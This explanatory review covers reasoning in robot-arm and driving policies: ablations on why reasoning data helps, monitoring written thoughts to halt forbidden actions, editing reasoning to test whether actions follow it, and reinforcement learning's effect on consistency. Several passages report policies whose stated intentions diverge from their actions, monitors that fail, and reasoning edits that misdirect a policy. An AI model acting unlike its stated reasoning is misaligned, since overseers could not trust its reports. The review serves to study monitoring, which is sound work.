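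Acting on outdated images does less harm when the scene is static. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Chen and colleagues' policies did better when they carried out ten planned actions before taking in a new image than when they took one in after every action.

### Why reasoning data helps robots

Chen and colleagues asked whether a robot could keep the benefit of reasoning data without the delay. The answer depends on why the data helps, and they considered three explanations. Learning to predict details such as a carrot's position may improve the network's *internal representations*, so that they capture what matters in a picture. Reasoning may act as a *curriculum*, in which the network first learns the easy step from "move left" to a motor command and then works up to the full task. Or the extra text may simply give the network *more computation* before it acts.

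A separate policy was trained to isolate each effect, and all the policies were trained on the same demonstrations. The reasoning data covered the plan, the current subtask, the positions of the objects and the gripper, and the next movement.

To test representations, they used *reasoning pre-training*, in which the network first learns only to write the reasoning, then only to act. They also tried *co-training*, which teaches both at once from separate examples, treating reasoning as an auxiliary task. In *reasoning dropout*, the network learns to write the reasoning and then the action, but training removes a random number of reasoning steps from each example, sometimes all of them, so the policy can act with or without reasoning.

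They tested the curriculum with *scaffolding*, which is the same as dropout except that the network reads the reasoning but never learns to write it. They tested computation by replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Training | Before acting, the policy | Simulated tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Does nothing extra | 67.4 | 50.5 |
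| Full reasoning | Writes its reasoning | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning pre-training | Does nothing extra | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning dropout | Does nothing extra | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Co-training | Does nothing extra | 69.3 | Not tested |
| Scaffolding | Does nothing extra | 70.3 | Not tested |
| Meaningless tokens | Reads 100 to 300 of them | 63.4 to 63.9 | Not tested |

Each simulated figure comes from 13,500 attempts, so even the small differences are probably real. The real-robot figures have standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

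The results best support the explanation based on representations, since pre-training and dropout both helped policies that wrote no reasoning when they acted. Pre-training's extra training steps probably don't explain its gain, because some of the other policies performed almost the same after half their usual training. Scaffolding's small gain weakly supports the curriculum explanation. The gap between scaffolding and dropout suggests that the network benefits from learning to write the reasoning, not just read it. Dropout also did much better than co-training, so letting the action depend on the reasoning during training seems to help.

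Meaningless tokens made the policy worse, which counts against the explanation that reasoning helps by giving the policy more computation. But unlike written reasoning, identical tokens can't store an intermediate result for later steps to use, so the test doesn't rule out every benefit of computing for longer.

Writing out the reasoning made a large difference on the real robot but none in simulation. The dropout policy on the real robot was an existing reasoning policy with its reasoning switched off, and it picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often than with reasoning on. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 90 simulated tasks are so narrow that the network can memorise the reasoning. They recommend full reasoning when success matters most, dropout for narrow tasks, and pre-training for varied tasks that need a fast policy. Pre-training can also use reasoning data that has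 no matching actions.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern with their robot, whose predicted path helped it in the real world but hurt it in simulation. They could run the same network with or without a predicted path because they had hidden between 0% and 100% of the paths in each training sequence. They give a similar explanation, that the simulated test scenes differed little from the training scenes.

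As a compromise, they also had the robot predict a new path only every 8, 16 or 32 steps. On one real task, predicting every 8 steps worked as well as predicting at every step, and success tended to fall as the gap grew. Each setting had only ten attempts, so it is uncertain exactly how large the gap can be before success falls. They describe the 8-step version as roughly eight times faster, but this can only apply to the reasoning. The network still predicts an action at every step, which takes about as long as predicting a path, so the total number of predictions falls by less than half. The saving would be much larger for a policy that writes out its reasoning in paragraphs.

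### Stopping and correcting the learner

Hu and Clune tested whether a program could prevent bad behaviour by scanning the thoughts their learner writes before each move and halting the learner when a thought contained a forbidden plan. This required no retraining. In three tests, they forbade touching red objects, picking up balls, and picking up whatever object the mission asked for. The last test was the hardest because it forbade what the learner was trained to do. Across five training runs, the method eliminated almost all of the forbidden behaviour in each test.

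They also measured how often the learner stated an action before taking it, not counting moving around. The score was almost perfect, even on missions much harder than those in training. This is the right measure for a program that halts the learner, because the danger is an action the learner doesn't announce. The measure doesn't show how often the learner announces one action and then does something else.

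These conditions are favourable for monitoring. The thoughts came from fixed rules, so a simple word search could find a forbidden plan, and nothing in training rewarded the learner for hiding one. Halting the learner is also a crude remedy, because a learner that isn't allowed to pick up the requested object can't finish its mission.

Halting works as long as the thoughts predict the actions, even if they don't cause them, but correcting a learner by changing its thoughts works only if the thoughts affect what it does. Hu and Clune's learner got near-perfect results with the solver's thoughts, which showed that its thoughts do affect its actions.

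Correction can also work on real driving data. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy that writes a sentence or so of reasoning before it plans a path. In one scene, the policy was turning left and the arrow for its lane was yellow, but it detected a green light for traffic going straight and planned to accelerate. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, the policy planned to slow down, and its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

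They then automated the correction. A second model reads the camera images and the unfinished reasoning, estimates the chance that the reasoning will turn out correct, and steers the choice of the next word when that chance is low. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by a language model. In simulated driving on the 300 scenes where the original policy strayed furthest from the human path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 scenes, they fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

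The correction makes each decision about 81% slower. A decision takes about 2.3 seconds on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 32 metres in that time.

### From stating reasons to acting on them

A learner trained to state reasons may not act on them. People often infer that it does, but that inference depends on several premises, any of which can be false.

One premise is that the reasons in the training data produced the expert's actions. This is true of the maze program's search marks but usually not of robot data, because people move the robot and a language model explains the movements later. Chen and colleagues used language models to write the plans and justifications for their simulated tasks. Because such explanations are rationales, even a learner that copied the data perfectly might not learn how the person chose each movement.

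The inference also assumes that the learner uses the reasons when it acts. But most of these policies can choose an action from the camera image and the instruction alone, much as the transformers trained on searches from the wrong maze found paths without relying on those searches.

A learner that uses the text may still not follow its meaning. Changing "grasp" to "release" could alter the action just because the input is unusual, without making the gripper open. A change in the action is therefore weaker evidence that the learner follows the meaning than a change that matches the new words.

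Finally, the learner has to be able to carry out its plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot policy whose written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks. It failed mostly because its actions didn't follow the plan, such as picking up the cream cheese when the plan said soup. They had the policy propose several sequences of actions, simulated the outcome of each, and used another model to choose the one that best matched the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks. The method requires a simulator that can predict what the actions will do.

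### Editing, deleting and swapping the reasoning

A trainer can test whether the reasoning governs the action by changing it and leaving everything else the same. The trainer saves a situation, lets the learner write its reasoning r, and records the action. The trainer then replaces r with an edited version r′, keeps the same image and instruction, and has the learner choose again. A useful measure is

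$$\Pr[\text{action fits } r' \mid \text{do}(r')] - \Pr[\text{action fits } r' \mid \text{do}(r)].$$

Suppose the edit changes "left" to "right". If the arm goes right 80% of the time after the edit and 10% of the time with the original text, the effect is 70 percentage points. The effect is about zero if the learner's reasoning doesn't influence its actions.

The test needs controls. Putting the learner's own reasoning back unchanged shows whether the editing process itself changes the action. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish, or deleting it, shows how much the action changes without meaningful text. Swapping in reasoning from another situation shows how the action changes when the text is complete and fluent but was written for different circumstances.

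Karnik and colleagues ran most of these tests on DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms. Each version attempted the same 100 simulated tasks.

| Reasoning supplied | Success (%) | Gripper command changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86 | 0 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 | 19.1 |
| "Holding" and "not holding" reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
| Objects renamed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Positions reversed | 88 | 24.2 |
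| "Grasp" and "release" reversed | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | 18.6 |

The text clearly affected the gripper, but its meaning didn't seem to matter. Reversing "grasp" and "release" changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did. None of the differences in success rate is statistically significant, though with 100 tasks an effect of up to about 10 points could go unnoticed.

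Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's stated intentions with the robot's finger movements. When the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way 9.0% of the time, the wrong way 14.9% of the time, and barely moved in the rest. Some of this lack of movement is expected, because a gripper that is already closed can't close again and the arm may need several rounds of actions to reach an object. But when the fingers moved, they went the stated way only 37.5% of the time. Correcting the reasoning automatically, as in the driving experiment, raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%. The policy's success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

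In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about DeepThinkVLA. They used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the picture doesn't show which task the robot should do. They renamed the objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts for each combination.

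| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5 |
| Objects renamed | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Objects renamed | Correct | 59.3 |

Correct reasoning restored more than half of the success lost to a wrong instruction, and all ten tasks improved. The right goal appeared only in the reasoning, so the policy must have used the reasoning's meaning. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would recover to within 5 to 15 points of the original rate, but it remained 38 points below. They inserted the correct reasoning by a slightly different route from the one the policy normally uses, which may have changed the size of the effect.

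The two sets of results are consistent if the policy relies on its reasoning mainly for information missing from its other inputs. It can get from the text which object to act on when the instruction is wrong, but it can judge from the camera when to close the gripper. Another result from Trinh and colleagues fits this explanation. Renaming objects in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points in an earlier run of the shared-scene tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other sets of tasks, where more of the goal can be inferred from the scene.

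Policies also differ in how much they rely on their reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which Huang and colleagues gave another robot policy, GraspVLA, reasoning that named one task and an instruction that named another. The robot did the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. Trinh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning in response to human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Policies like these are easy to correct, but anyone who can edit their reasoning can also misdirect them.

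### How reinforcement learning changes the reasoning

Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which usually rewards the final action or answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 responses from Alpamayo models before and after this stage. The planned paths often improved even when a human annotator judged the reasoning no better or worse than before, so better driving isn't good evidence of better reasoning.

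They then trained their own driving policy with several rewards. A language model checked whether the reasoning matched the scene, whether each step followed from the previous one, and whether the planned path matched both the stated decision and its justification. The table shows the share of responses that passed all five checks on about 20,000 new scenes, and the average error of the planned path.

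| Training | Path error | Passed all checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reward for reasoning that helps predict the answer | 5.55 | 25.0 |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Rewards for an accurate path and consistent reasoning | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Rewarding accurate paths made the reasoning more consistent, although it was still inconsistent more than half the time. Rewarding reasoning that made the answer easier to predict didn't help. LeAct selects explanations on a similar principle, so a high LeAct score doesn't show that an explanation is sound.

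The direct reward for consistency worked best, though it slightly reduced accuracy. But the model that supplied this reward was trained on judgements from the same language model that scored the test, so some of the gain may reflect that language model's particular standards. The benefit in unusual situations is also unproven. When Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, their policy both recognised the hazard and responded properly in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for the best of the other policies, a difference of about two scenes.

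Consistency is also weaker evidence than an editing test. Foutter and colleagues prove that if a policy's actions come from its reasoning, the reasoning will pass their checks. The converse is false, because a policy could base its path on the image alone and still produce reasoning that matches the path perfectly.

The optimistic view is that imitation encourages a learner to use its reasoning and later training can preserve the habit. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning relied on their own reasoning more than ordinary chat models or models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did. The paper suggests that the copied text teaches procedures and that these models faced less pressure to write reasoning that people like. Trinh and colleagues also cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that if a model can't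 do a task without writing out its reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them.

Sceptics reply that training rarely rewards the connection between reasoning and action. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding correct answers favours any text that helps the model reach them, whether or not it is a valid argument for the answer. Imitation has a similar weakness, since *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models can improve by training on reasoning that ends in wrong answers. Trinh and colleagues cite Shiromani and Richter, who found that monitors with good average scores failed on the inputs where no other safeguard would have caught the problem.

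The sceptics' case is stronger for robots that can get what they need from the camera, and the optimists' case is stronger for tasks that are too hard without written steps. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning affected which object it acted on but did not reliably affect when it opened its gripper, so a policy can pass an editing test for one behaviour and fail it for another. Trainers who want to use the reasoning as a safeguard should edit the statements about the behaviour they want to prevent, check that the action changes to match, and repeat the test after any further training.
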